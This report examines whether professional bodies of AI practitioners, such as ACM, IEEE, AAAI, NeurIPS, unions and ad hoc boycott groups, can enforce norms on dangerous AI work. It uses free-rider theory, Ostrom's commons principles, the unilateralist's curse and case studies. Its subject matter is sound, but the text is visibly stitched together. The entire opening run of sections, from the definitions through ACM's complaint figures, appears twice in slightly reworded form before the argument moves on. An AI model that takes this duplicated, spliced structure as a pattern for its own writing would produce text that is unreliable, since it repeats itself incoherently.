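# Can professional bodies of practitioners enforce norms on dangerous AI work?

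## Who the practitioners are and what enforcement means

In professional self-regulation, people in a technical occupation set rules for their own work and act against colleagues who break them. Doctors and lawyers do this with powers granted by governments. Scientists have occasionally done it without such powers, and a few times they have agreed not to pursue a line of research because they thought it too dangerous. In 1974, for example, a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources.

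Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that it may become dangerous, which is the main reason to ask whether they could restrain themselves in a similar way. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that a 2015 open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI drew more than 8,000 signatures, and that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed another letter that year about weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three are frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models. A surgeon whom the profession judges dangerous can lose the right to operate, but an AI researcher cannot be struck off a register because nobody needs a licence to train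 an AI model and no such register exists.

Practitioners are the people who do the technical work, here mainly researchers and engineers in machine learning (ML), the method of training programs on data that is used to build nearly all current AI. Writers define the group differently. Belfield's "AI community" includes graduate students, campaigners and the staff of non-profits. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, counts only researchers and engineers in corporate and academic labs, and leaves out the annotators and content moderators whose labour the models also depend on. The narrower group matters more for enforcement because its members can refuse to build models, while campaigners don't build them in the first place. Annotators can also withhold their work, but a contractor on a gig platform has far less power over an employer than a researcher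 with a doctorate.

### Enforcing, persuading and petitioning

A norm is a shared rule about what members of a group should not do, or should do only under stated safeguards. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work, for a set time or until some condition is met. A refusal, which can be much smaller in scale, is a decision by one person or a group not to do a kind of work or not to take money for it.

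Enforcement means making the consequences of breaking a norm bad enough that people who would prefer to break it follow it anyway. People who already agree with the norm will follow it without enforcement.

Suppose 300 researchers know how to train models that copy themselves onto other machines, and their professional society adopts a norm against doing this outside a sealed test facility. One of them, Lena, thinks the danger is exaggerated, and a start-up offers her $100,000 to do the work in an ordinary data centre. If colleagues show her the evidence and she changes her mind, they have persuaded her. If the legislature bans the work at the society's request and she declines the offer because she fears prosecution, the state has enforced the norm. The society itself has enforced it only if she still thinks the rule is silly but declines because the society's journals would refuse her papers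 and its members would stop working with her.

If Lena puts the chance of anyone finding out at one in four, the threat outweighs the offer only if she values those losses at more than $400,000. If the work is secret and the chance is one in a hundred, she has to value them at more than $10 million, and no professional society can take that much away from her. The start-up can also turn to a substitute, which is a person, firm, country or machine that will do the work if the members will not. A good substitute can make Lena's decision irrelevant.

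The three routes look alike from the outside because Lena turns the money down in all of them. This makes the historical record harder to interpret. If a community kept a norm while everyone agreed with it, or while nobody was offering much to break it, its record is little evidence of what it could enforce.

### Five kinds of professional body

This report uses "professional body" broadly, to mean any organisation through which practitioners act together. Such a body can enforce norms to the extent that it can withhold something violators need.

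Licensing boards have the strongest sanction. Britain's General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors, and a doctor removed from it loses the right to practise as one. University researchers have never had an equivalent. The American Association of University Professors acknowledges this in its statement on ethics, reprinted in *Trustees Board Retreat* (2024), which contrasts academics with lawyers and doctors, whose associations police members in private practice.

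A learned society such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) can withhold membership, honours and office. People can do without these, though they may not want to. A conference or journal can withhold publication. If Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, refuses a paper, that is serious for a doctoral student who needs papers to get a job.

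A union can enforce norms by withholding labour. Employees of Google's parent company formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but the best-known stoppage there came earlier and without a union. Belfield reports that 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day in November 2018 over sexual harassment, and that this helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. That dispute was about working conditions, a large majority sympathised, and only one day's work was at stake, so it differs considerably from a strike against building a product.

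The last kind is the ad hoc committee or group, which practitioners set up for one purpose and which has only the influence its members bring to it. In April 2018, 50 researchers declared a boycott of all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), because they believed that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not do such work. The signatories gave up little by joining the boycott, and KAIST, as a university with an international reputation to protect, had more to lose from it than an arms company would have had.

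### How machine learning research is organised

Entry to the field is open. Anyone can learn the methods from online courses, and employers set their own hiring standards. Researchers can publish without a conference's approval by posting papers on a preprint server, a public archive of papers that have not gone through peer review. Conferences still confer prestige and help people find jobs, but they do not control whether a result becomes public.

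Frontier work is different because it takes a great deal of money and computing power, and a few companies do most of it. Reis argues that these companies now hold a kind of power that used to belong to states, and that governments often prefer to rely on them than to constrain them. Reis makes this argument in a position paper and offers no measurements, but it matters for a professional body seeking outside backing, because a government asked to support the body's norm may side with the company instead.

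Nearly all practitioners are employees, so their bargaining power depends on how much their employers need them. Belfield thought in 2020 that employers needed them a lot, and attributed the successes of AI activism to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. Specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, had said that researchers should vote with their feet, since "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield also noted that few people in technology companies belong to a union (more do in universities), so their bargaining power came mostly from individuals' ability to leave. They would lose that power if talent stopped being scarce. In 2025 Reis wrote that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened.

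The high pay cuts both ways. It shows that employers badly want these people, and it raises the price of refusing.

### What the societies can do to a member

Three learned societies have written rules for disciplining members who work in AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the main international society for computing and a large publisher and conference sponsor. IEEE covers electrical engineering and much of computing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is smaller and specializes in AI. Joining AAAI requires only an accepted application and payment of dues, and AAAI ends the membership of anyone who stops paying.

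The sanctions below come from the bylaws of IEEE (2022) and AAAI, and from the enforcement procedures that ACM had in place in 2022.

| Society | Who decides | Vote needed | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | A hearing board, then the Board of Directors | Two-thirds at each stage | Letter of censure; loss of Senior Member or Fellow grade; suspension; expulsion |
| AAAI | The Executive Council, after a hearing | Two-thirds of all its members | Suspension; expulsion |
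| ACM | The ethics committee's chair with the chief executive; if the member contests it, the Council or a panel of three | Three-quarters of the whole Council, or two of the three panellists | Letter of admonishment; counselling; community service; bars on attending conferences, volunteering or publishing; suspension; expulsion |

ACM's publication ban is the penalty that could actually hurt a researcher. It also applies to non-members, because ACM requires every author, reviewer and editor to accept its publication policies. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) sets out five levels of offence. The third brings a one-year ban from all ACM venues, the fourth a two-year ban, and the fifth a five-year ban plus a notice to the offender's employer.

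ACM also has a system for enforcing its bans. SIGCHI, its special interest group on human-computer interaction, described a confidential database in which conference chairs and journal editors must look people up before appointing them. A chair who finds a match learns that a sanction applies, but not the offence or the length of the ban. But someone barred only from attending can still be an author if a co-author presents the paper, and SIGCHI found reviewing much harder to monitor than submissions.

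A professional society can bar a computer scientist from publishing in a large part of the field's literature for years, as ACM did in 2021. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* reported that ACM's Council had voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor at the University of Florida, and had banned Li from publishing with ACM until 2036. Investigators had found that Li leaked reviewers' names and scores to a student, had the student draft favourable comments for reviewers to post, and pressed the student to publish work that the student feared was wrong.

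That was an offence against peer review. ACM's listed publication penalties are for similar offences, such as plagiarism, falsified data, undisclosed conflicts of interest and coercion. An honest, well-reviewed paper that made a dangerous capability easier to build would break none of those rules.

In January 2019, AAAI adopted a code of ethics, adapted from ACM's, under which "extraordinary care should be taken to identify and mitigate potential risks" in ML systems, and a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment or should not be deployed. Members who breach the code risk suspension or expulsion, so the norm is enforceable on paper. To enforce it, though, the Council would have to decide by a two-thirds vote that a particular model's risks could not be reliably predicted, that its developers had reassessed it too rarely, and that a particular member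 was to blame. The executives who decide on deployment need not be members. A company would also hold much of the evidence. The code allows members to disclose confidential material to appropriate authorities when it is evidence of a breach, but AAAI cannot release anyone from an employment contract.

ACM's Committee on Disclosure gave rough yearly figures for the complaints ACM receives in a 2023 piece in Communications of the ACM. There were about 100 publication complaints, of which some 35 were actionable, and between 5 and 10 complaints under the code of ethics, of which 2 to 5 were solid enough to investigate. These ethics figures are low for an organisation whose work reaches millions of people. That could mean that breaches are rare or that hardly anyone reports them, and I see no way to tell which from the totals.

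## Who the practitioners are and what enforcement means

In professional self-regulation, people in a technical occupation set rules for their own work and act against colleagues who break them. Doctors and lawyers do this under powers that governments have granted them. Scientists have occasionally done it without such powers, and a few times they have agreed not to pursue a line of research because they thought it too dangerous. In 1974, for example, a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources.

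Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that it may become dangerous, which is the main reason to ask whether they could restrain themselves in a similar way. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counted more than 8,000 signatures on a 2015 open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers who supported another letter that year on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These three are frontier companies, meaning they develop the most capable AI models. Surgeons can lose the right to operate if their profession judges them dangerous, but nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so there is no register from which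 an AI researcher could be removed.

Practitioners are the people who do the technical work, in this case mainly researchers and engineers in machine learning (ML), which trains programs on data and underlies nearly all current AI. Belfield's "AI community" also includes graduate students, campaigners and the staff of non-profits. But Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, counts only researchers and engineers in corporate and academic labs, and leaves out the annotators and content moderators whose labour the models also depend on. The narrower group matters more for enforcement because campaigners don't build models and so can't refuse to build them. Annotators can withhold their work, but a contractor on a gig platform has far less power over an employer than a researcher with a doctorate.

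### Enforcing, persuading and petitioning

A norm is a shared rule about what members of a group should not do, or should do only under stated safeguards. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work, for a set time or until some condition is met. Refusal, which can be much smaller in scale, is when one person or a group declines to do a kind of work or to take money for it.

Enforcement means making the consequences of breaking a norm serious enough that people who would prefer to break it follow it anyway. People who already agree with the norm will follow it without enforcement.

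Suppose 300 researchers know how to train models that copy themselves onto other machines, and their society adopts a norm against doing this outside a sealed test facility. One of them, Lena, thinks the danger is exaggerated, and a start-up offers her $100,000 to do the work in an ordinary data centre. If colleagues show her the evidence and she changes her mind, they have persuaded her. If the society petitions the legislature and wins a ban, and she turns the money down because she fears prosecution, the state has enforced the norm at the society's request. The society itself has enforced the norm only if she still thinks it is silly but turns the money down because the society's journals would refuse her papers and its members would stop working with her.

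If Lena puts the chance of being found out at one in four, those losses have to be worth more than $400,000 to her before the threat outweighs the offer. If the work is secret and the chance is one in a hundred, they have to be worth more than $10 million, and few societies could take that much away from anyone. The start-up may also find a substitute, meaning a person, firm, country or machine that will do the work if the members will not, and a good one can make Lena's decision irrelevant. A body that wants to enforce a norm therefore needs agreement on the hazard, known membership, visible breaches, a means of pressure, a bearable burden, few substitutes and outside backing.

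The three routes look alike from the outside because Lena turns the money down in all of them. This makes the historical record harder to interpret. If a community kept a norm while everyone agreed with it, or while nobody was offering much to break it, that is weak evidence of what the community could have enforced.

### Five kinds of professional body

A professional body, in the broad sense, is any organisation through which practitioners act together. The norms it can enforce depend on its lever, meaning something a violator needs that the body can withhold.

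A licensing board has the strongest sanction. Britain's General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors, and anyone removed from it loses the right to practise as a doctor. Academics have no equivalent. The American Association of University Professors acknowledges this in its statement on ethics (reprinted in *Trustees Board Retreat*, 2024), contrasting academics with lawyers and doctors, whose associations police members in private practice.

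A learned society such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) can withhold membership, honours and office, all of which people can do without, even if reluctantly. A conference or journal can withhold publication. If Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, refuses to publish a paper, that is serious for a doctoral student who needs papers to get a job.

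A union can enforce norms by withholding labour. Employees of Google's parent company formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but the best-known stoppage there came earlier. Belfield reports that 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day in November 2018 over sexual harassment, and that this helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. A one-day walkout over working conditions is quite different from a strike against building a product.

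The last kind is the ad hoc committee or group, which practitioners set up for one purpose and whose influence comes from its members. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) over concerns that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not do such work. The signatories probably gave up little by joining the boycott, and KAIST, as a university with an international reputation to protect, had more to lose than the arms company would have had.

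### How machine learning research is organised

Entry to the field is open. Online courses teach the methods, and employers set their own hiring standards. Researchers can publish without a conference's approval by posting papers on preprint servers, which are public archives of papers that have not gone through peer review. Conferences still confer prestige and help people find jobs, but they do not control whether a result becomes public.

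Frontier work is different because it takes a great deal of money and computing power, and a few companies do most of it. Reis argues that these companies now exercise power much as states do, and that governments often have reason to rely on them instead of constraining them. Reis offers no measurements, but if the argument is even roughly right, a professional body that asks a government to help enforce its norm may find that the government sides with the company.

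Nearly all practitioners are employees, so their power to enforce norms depends a lot on how badly their employers need them. In 2020 Belfield attributed the successes of AI activism to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had advised researchers to vote with their feet, since "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield also noted that few people in technology companies belong to a union (more do in universities), so their bargaining power came mostly from individuals' ability to leave, and would last only as long as the scarcity did. By 2025 Reis wrote that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened.

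The high pay cuts both ways, too. It shows how much employers want these people, and it raises the price of refusing.

### What the societies can do to a member

Three learned societies have written rules for disciplining members who work in AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a worldwide computing society and a large publisher and conference sponsor. IEEE covers electrical engineering and much of computing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) specializes in AI. People join AAAI by applying and paying dues, and they lose their membership if they stop paying.

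IEEE (2022) and AAAI list their sanctions in their bylaws. ACM set out its sanctions in the enforcement procedures it had in 2022.

| Society | Who decides | Vote needed | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | A hearing board, then the Board of Directors | Two-thirds at each stage | Letter of censure; loss of Senior Member or Fellow grade; suspension; expulsion |
| AAAI | The Executive Council, after a hearing | Two-thirds of all its members | Suspension; expulsion |
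| ACM | The ethics committee's chair with the chief executive; if the member contests it, the Council or a panel of three | Three-quarters of the whole Council, or two of the three panellists | Letter of admonishment; counselling; community service; bars on attending conferences, volunteering or publishing; suspension; expulsion |

A publication ban is the ACM penalty most likely to hurt a researcher. It can also apply to non-members, because ACM requires every author, reviewer and editor to accept its publication policies to take part. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) has five levels. The third carries a one-year ban from all ACM venues, the fourth a two-year ban, and the fifth a five-year ban plus a notice to the offender's employer.

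ACM also has a system for enforcing bans. SIGCHI, its special interest group on human-computer interaction, described a confidential database that people who appoint conference and committee volunteers must check for each candidate. Someone who finds a match learns that a sanction applies, but not what the offence was or how long the ban lasts. But a person whom ACM has barred only from attending conferences can still be an author if a co-author presents the paper, and SIGCHI found reviewing much harder to monitor than submissions.

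A professional society can keep a computer scientist from publishing in a good part of the field's literature for years, as ACM did in 2021. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that the Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor at the University of Florida, and that ACM banned Li from publishing in its venues until 2036. Investigators had found that Li passed reviewers' names and scores to a student, had the student draft comments for reviewers to post, and coerced the student into publishing after the student raised concerns about incorrect or falsified results.

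That was an offence against peer review. The offences for which ACM lists publication penalties are similar, and include plagiarism, falsified data, undisclosed conflicts of interest and coercion. An honest, well-reviewed paper that made a dangerous capability easier to build would not fall under any of them.

AAAI does have a norm relevant to dangerous work. In its code of ethics, adapted from ACM's and adopted in January 2019, AAAI wrote that "extraordinary care should be taken to identify and mitigate potential risks" in ML systems, and that a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment or should stay undeployed. Members who breach the code risk suspension or expulsion, so the norm is enforceable on paper. To enforce it, however, the Council would have to decide by a two-thirds vote that a particular model's future risks could not be reliably predicted,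 that its developers had reassessed it too rarely, and that a particular member was to blame. Company executives usually decide on deployment, and they need not be members. The company would also hold much of the evidence. The code lets members disclose confidential evidence of a breach to appropriate authorities, but AAAI cannot release anyone from an employment contract.

The societies seem to use their ethics codes sparingly. In Communications of the ACM in 2023, ACM's Committee on Disclosure reported roughly 100 publication complaints a year, of which about 35 were actionable. It reported 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code of ethics, of which 2 to 5 were solid enough to investigate, in an organisation whose work reaches millions of people. These figures don't show whether breaches are rare or rarely reported.

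The same committee proposed telling more people about serious offenders, but a law firm warned ACM that the risk of a defamation claim would be "significant". News about offenders spreads anyway, and the committee had seen communities shun them well beyond any penalty ACM had imposed. Many researchers may fear this shunning most, but no official can impose it, and it depends on colleagues already agreeing that the person did wrong.

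Courts will back a society that follows its own rules, at least in New York. IEEE removed the president of its Signal Processing Society and barred her from leadership posts through 2027 over statements it judged harmful to another member's reputation. An appeals court upheld the decision in December 2025 (*In re Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, FindLaw). The judges treated the bylaws as a contract between the society and its members, and asked whether IEEE had stayed within its authority, followed its procedures and acted rationally. They also found that the penalty was not so disproportionate as to shock one's sense of fairness. Courts might well do the same if IEEE enforced a safety norm in its code of ethics. But the contract binds only members, and an ML engineer who never joined IEEE, or who resigns, keeps the same job and salary.

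IEEE's constitution also forbids it to bargain collectively over pay and working conditions, so it cannot use that to enforce norms. But its board has an unusual power to support engineers whose livelihood is at risk because they kept to the code of ethics. It may publish findings in their favour or join a court case as a friend of the court. This support makes following a norm less risky, which can change Lena's calculation as surely as a penalty can. The board decides case by case and has no obligation to help anyone.

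The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, governs people through their participation. Everyone who takes part, including reviewers and sponsors, must accept the *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct*, which is about respectful behaviour at its events. NeurIPS can review an incident without the consent of the person who reported it. Any more ambitious norm would be for its board to adopt. Of the 15 officers and members listed on *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026), eight work for companies, four of them for Google or Google DeepMind. Their jobs don't show that they would vote for their employers' interests, but the other seven are one short of a majority of the full board, so a norm that hurt all those employers would need at least one vote from their own staff to win such a majority.

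### What counts as success

Did people keep the norm? If so, who kept it, and for how long? Did the dangerous work happen later or more safely than it otherwise would have?

The KAIST boycott shows how quickly the effects of enforcement become hard to establish. The university soon said that it would keep the norm. Whether it did, and for how many years, depends on what happened in its laboratories. Whether the boycott delayed any autonomous weapon depends on how much the arms company had needed KAIST, what it did next, and with whom.

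The last question is the one that matters for safety, and it is the hardest to answer because it requires guessing what would have happened without an agreement. Researchers might have dropped the work anyway for lack of money, or the government might have banned it within the year. Delay is also worth more when someone uses it to build safeguards. And a norm can reduce safety. If 290 of Lena's 300 colleagues keep their norm for a decade and the ten least careful carry on alone, the society will have an excellent compliance record, but the self-copying models will come from the people it would least have trusted to make them.

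## Theories of when experts can restrain themselves

The ten colleagues who ignore the norm in Lena's field benefit from everyone else's caution without giving anything up. Economists call such people free riders, and most theory about group restraint starts with them.

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. He thought this held even when the members agreed unanimously on the goal and on how to reach it. His argument challenged the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it together.

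Suppose 1,000 researchers could each turn down a dangerous project at a personal cost of $20,000, and each refusal makes the world safer by an amount worth $100 to each of them. One refusal is worth $100,000 to the group, five times what it costs, but the person who refuses gets only $100 of that and ends up $19,900 worse off. If all 1,000 refuse, each comes out $80,000 ahead, but any one of them would have done better still by taking the money while the others refused. If the same $100,000 benefit were shared among only four people, each refusal would return $25,000 to the person who made it, so self-interest would be enough reason to refuse. Olson exempted small groups for this kind of reason, though he expected that even they would usually stop short of the best level of effort.

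David Hume had made a similar point in 1739–40, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* recounts. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Restraint is harder still in one respect, because it leaves no visible result like a drainage ditch, so someone who refrained from training a model looks just like someone who trained it in secret.

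Most readers of Olson would probably agree that his theory only partly describes scientists who fear a catastrophe, since it assumes that people mostly pursue their own welfare.

Olson wrote that his theory of collective action was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. Many people who back a safety norm do so for the sake of strangers, and someone who cares enough about strangers will refuse the work whatever their colleagues do. But the norm also has to hold for the least altruistic person able to break it.

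### What a threat has to be worth

Lena's sums apply to any free rider who faces a sanction. A self-interested member keeps a norm when

p × S > G

where p is the chance that a breach brings punishment, S is what the punishment costs the member, and G is the gain from breaking the norm. Say the gain is 100 and the sanction is 300. If p is 0.2, the expected loss is 60 and the member breaks the norm. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 150 and the member keeps it. The switch comes at one in three. A body that can't raise p above 0.2 would need a sanction of more than 500.

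In this inequality, p is the probability that colleagues notice a breach, someone reports it, and a committee votes to punish it. If colleagues notice half of all breaches and the committee punishes half of those, p is 0.25 and the expected loss is 75, which is again less than the gain from breaking the norm.

Restraint also depends on whether others can respond to a violation in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between the United States and China would hold only while each country still had time to answer a secret advance by the other. A professional body has a milder version of this problem. The prospect of later expulsion may deter a member from building a dangerous model, but if it doesn't, the model will already exist when the hearing starts.

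The gain from breaking a norm can also grow as more people comply. If ten laboratories compete for a prize worth 1,000, each can expect about 100. If nine of them stop, the tenth can expect the whole 1,000, and a sanction of 300 is too small to deter it even if detection is certain. So a campaign that persuades nine laboratories to stop may leave the last one harder to restrain than it was at the start.

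Someone also has to punish violators. Reporting a colleague takes time and makes enemies, while every member benefits from the report, so enforcement has its own free-rider problem. Threatening punishment takes little effort while everyone obeys, but a society that has to expel thirty people needs lawyers and the continued support of its remaining members.

### One dissenter is enough

Restraint can fail even when no one is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. All of them want what is best for the world, and most think publication is too risky. But one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

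The group's decision in such a case belongs to its most optimistic member. If each of n people independently has a probability q of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of breaching the norm, the chance of at least one breach is about 23% among five people and 64% among twenty. Cutting each person's chance to 1% lowers the risk for twenty people to 18%, and getting it below 10% requires cutting each person's chance to about 0.5%. If the 5% is a yearly risk, a group of five is more likely than not to have a breach within three years.

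Bostrom and colleagues derived q, the chance that any one person acts, from errors of judgment. In their example, the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each person's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of people would mistake it for a good idea, and with four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about a half.

These figures assume that people err independently. Researchers who read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories probably share many of their mistakes, which lowers the risk. If twenty people always reached the same verdict, they would be no more likely to go ahead than one person, so the chance that at least one of twenty real researchers goes ahead is between 5% and 64%.

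As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence before acting. If they can't talk, each can estimate the initiative's value given that everyone else has decided against it, and require a stronger case before acting. Or they can keep their own opinions but act as the group decides, for instance by holding a vote. Bostrom and colleagues counted the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research as an example of this last approach.

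One objection is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have sided with Ellsberg. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side. A professional body doesn't have to settle that argument for all of science, but it needs to stop members from creating dangers on their own authority while leaving them free to report dangers.

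The principle is also hard to enforce because the people who most need restraining are very sure they are right, which makes them the least inclined to defer.

### What happens to a job that someone refuses

Unlike a threat, refusal directly removes labour from a project. If a share r of the workforce refuses and the employer replaces a share s of those people, the project loses r × (1 − s) of its labour.

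If 30% of practitioners refuse to do the work and their employer replaces 90% of them, it loses 3% of its workforce. In a tight labour market where it can replace only half, it loses 15%, so the same sacrifice by the same people has five times the effect.

Replacements may also take time to hire or be less productive. If hiring takes six months, an employer who eventually replaces 90% of the people who left still loses 16.5% of the first year's labour. If the new staff produce four-fifths as much as the people they replaced, the lasting loss is 8.4% instead of 3%. Averages can also mislead when a project depends on three people who know how to keep a training run from failing. Their refusal could stop the project for months, while thirty others might leave without much effect.

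This analysis does not cover what happens to the refusers' influence inside the firm. If the cautious 30% leave and the employer replaces them with people who don't share their worries, the project loses 3% of its labour and nearly all of its internal critics.

### Villages and professions

Some groups do govern themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career on them, and Ostrom described Olson's argument as a provocation that became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* compared long-lived arrangements for sharing pastures, fisheries and irrigation water with others that had failed. She drew eight design principles from the durable ones:

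1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's burdens match their benefits.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments accept the group's right to make its own rules.
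8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation, with small groups inside bigger ones.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine and so had a reason to enforce the rule.

Ostrom's evidence is better than most in this field because it includes failures. But restraint is easier for the herders she describes than for researchers. Cows on a hillside are easy to count, and herders who overgraze a pasture ruin their own livelihood, while the victims of dangerous research may live on another continent and have no say in the rules. Villagers also expect to deal with each other for decades, whereas a researcher can change employer, city and subfield within a year.

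Professions are closer to the case of AI. A profession has a jurisdiction when others accept its claim to control a kind of work. Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) described how professions compete for jurisdictions and press their claims in the legal system, in public opinion and in the workplace. Beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, but Abbott argued that only a system of abstract knowledge lets an occupation redefine its tasks and "defend them from interlopers" (quoted in the blog post *The professions as an object of study*, 2008). Machine learning has plenty of abstract knowledge, but its practitioners have never used it to gain an exclusive right to train models.

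In a separate comparison of ethics codes, Abbott found that enforcement depends on how visible the offence is and that the codes emphasise obligations to colleagues. ACM's penalties fit both findings. Leaking a reviewer's name wrongs a colleague and leaves an email trail, while a dangerous but honest paper mostly harms people outside the field.

Sociologists disagree about what professional codes are for. Functionalists argue that society needs some control over experts, who could otherwise use their exclusive knowledge solely for their own benefit, as *Profession and Professional Ethics* puts it. The monopolist account is that codes and licences protect a profession's market by keeping competitors out and making high fees look respectable.

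Both can be true of the same rule, and the market protection may help with enforcement. Doctors fear losing their licences partly because a licence is valuable, and it is valuable partly because other people can't practise without one. A professional body that wants a strong sanction therefore has a reason to restrict entry, but restricting entry gives outsiders a reason to distrust its motives. If established AI researchers proposed that only they should train large models, newcomers could reasonably question how far the proposal was motivated by safety.

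### Why AI activists had some success

Belfield's 2020 analysis, also a source for the previous section, applied two theories to AI activism, one about epistemic communities and one about bargaining between workers and employers. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want similar policies. For each theory, Belfield took five factors from earlier scholars and judged how far the AI community had them.

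| Theory | What helps the group | Belfield's judgment in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | An uncertain and prominent issue | Present, though the novelty would fade |
| Epistemic community | Access to decision-makers | Good, in companies and governments |
| Epistemic community | Respected data, technical subject matter, and aims that suit existing institutions | Good on bias and error rates; weak on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
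| Epistemic community | An early or technical stage of policymaking | Present, though debates would become more settled |
| Epistemic community | Credibility, and more cohesion than rivals | Fairly strong, with an unclear future |
| Bargaining | Products that expose the employer to pressure | Favourable: constant maintenance and a consumer public |
| Bargaining | The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few unions and many non-disclosure agreements |
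| Bargaining | Production that relies on scarce skills | Favourable: replacements were hard to find |
| Bargaining | General economic conditions | Favourable: demand for talent exceeded supply |
| Bargaining | Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong, but a larger field might be less cohesive |

The epistemic theory mostly explains persuasion. Access and credibility help experts convince a minister, but give them no power over a colleague who remains unconvinced. The bargaining theory comes closer to explaining enforcement because it involves losses that one side can impose on the other, but those losses fall on the employer. A strike at one company puts no pressure on a researcher at another, and may bring that researcher's company more business.

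Belfield left open how long AI talent would stay scarce. Estimates of the world's supply ranged from 22,400 people to 300,000, so it is hard to judge how easily employers could replace workers. Universities were training more people, but demand was also rising. On commitment, Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This suggests that people in AI are unusually willing to leave, but it doesn't show that their leaving kept the products from being built.

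In an appendix, Belfield also treated employees as veto players, meaning people whose agreement a change requires. If military AI needs the consent of government, management and staff, then staff can block it, but only as long as management can't replace them and the government can't turn to another supplier.

Belfield built the explanation from a handful of prominent campaigns between 2013 and 2019. With ten factors and so few cases, it is hard to tell which factors caused the successes, and either theory could explain them.

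### Technologies that people held back

Two projects have tried to assemble a larger set of cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. By Maas's account, governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb was never built.

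The reasons for restraint varied. Some technologies looked too expensive or unworkable, and others were dropped because of infighting or diplomatic bargaining. Maas found that concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure seemed decisive in only a few cases, but concluded that the record of restraint was still better than rational self-interest would predict. However, that record is mostly about governments and officials, and a state can cancel its own bomb program without having to discipline large numbers of independent scientists.

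The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group investigated and eleven it considered plausible but had not looked into.

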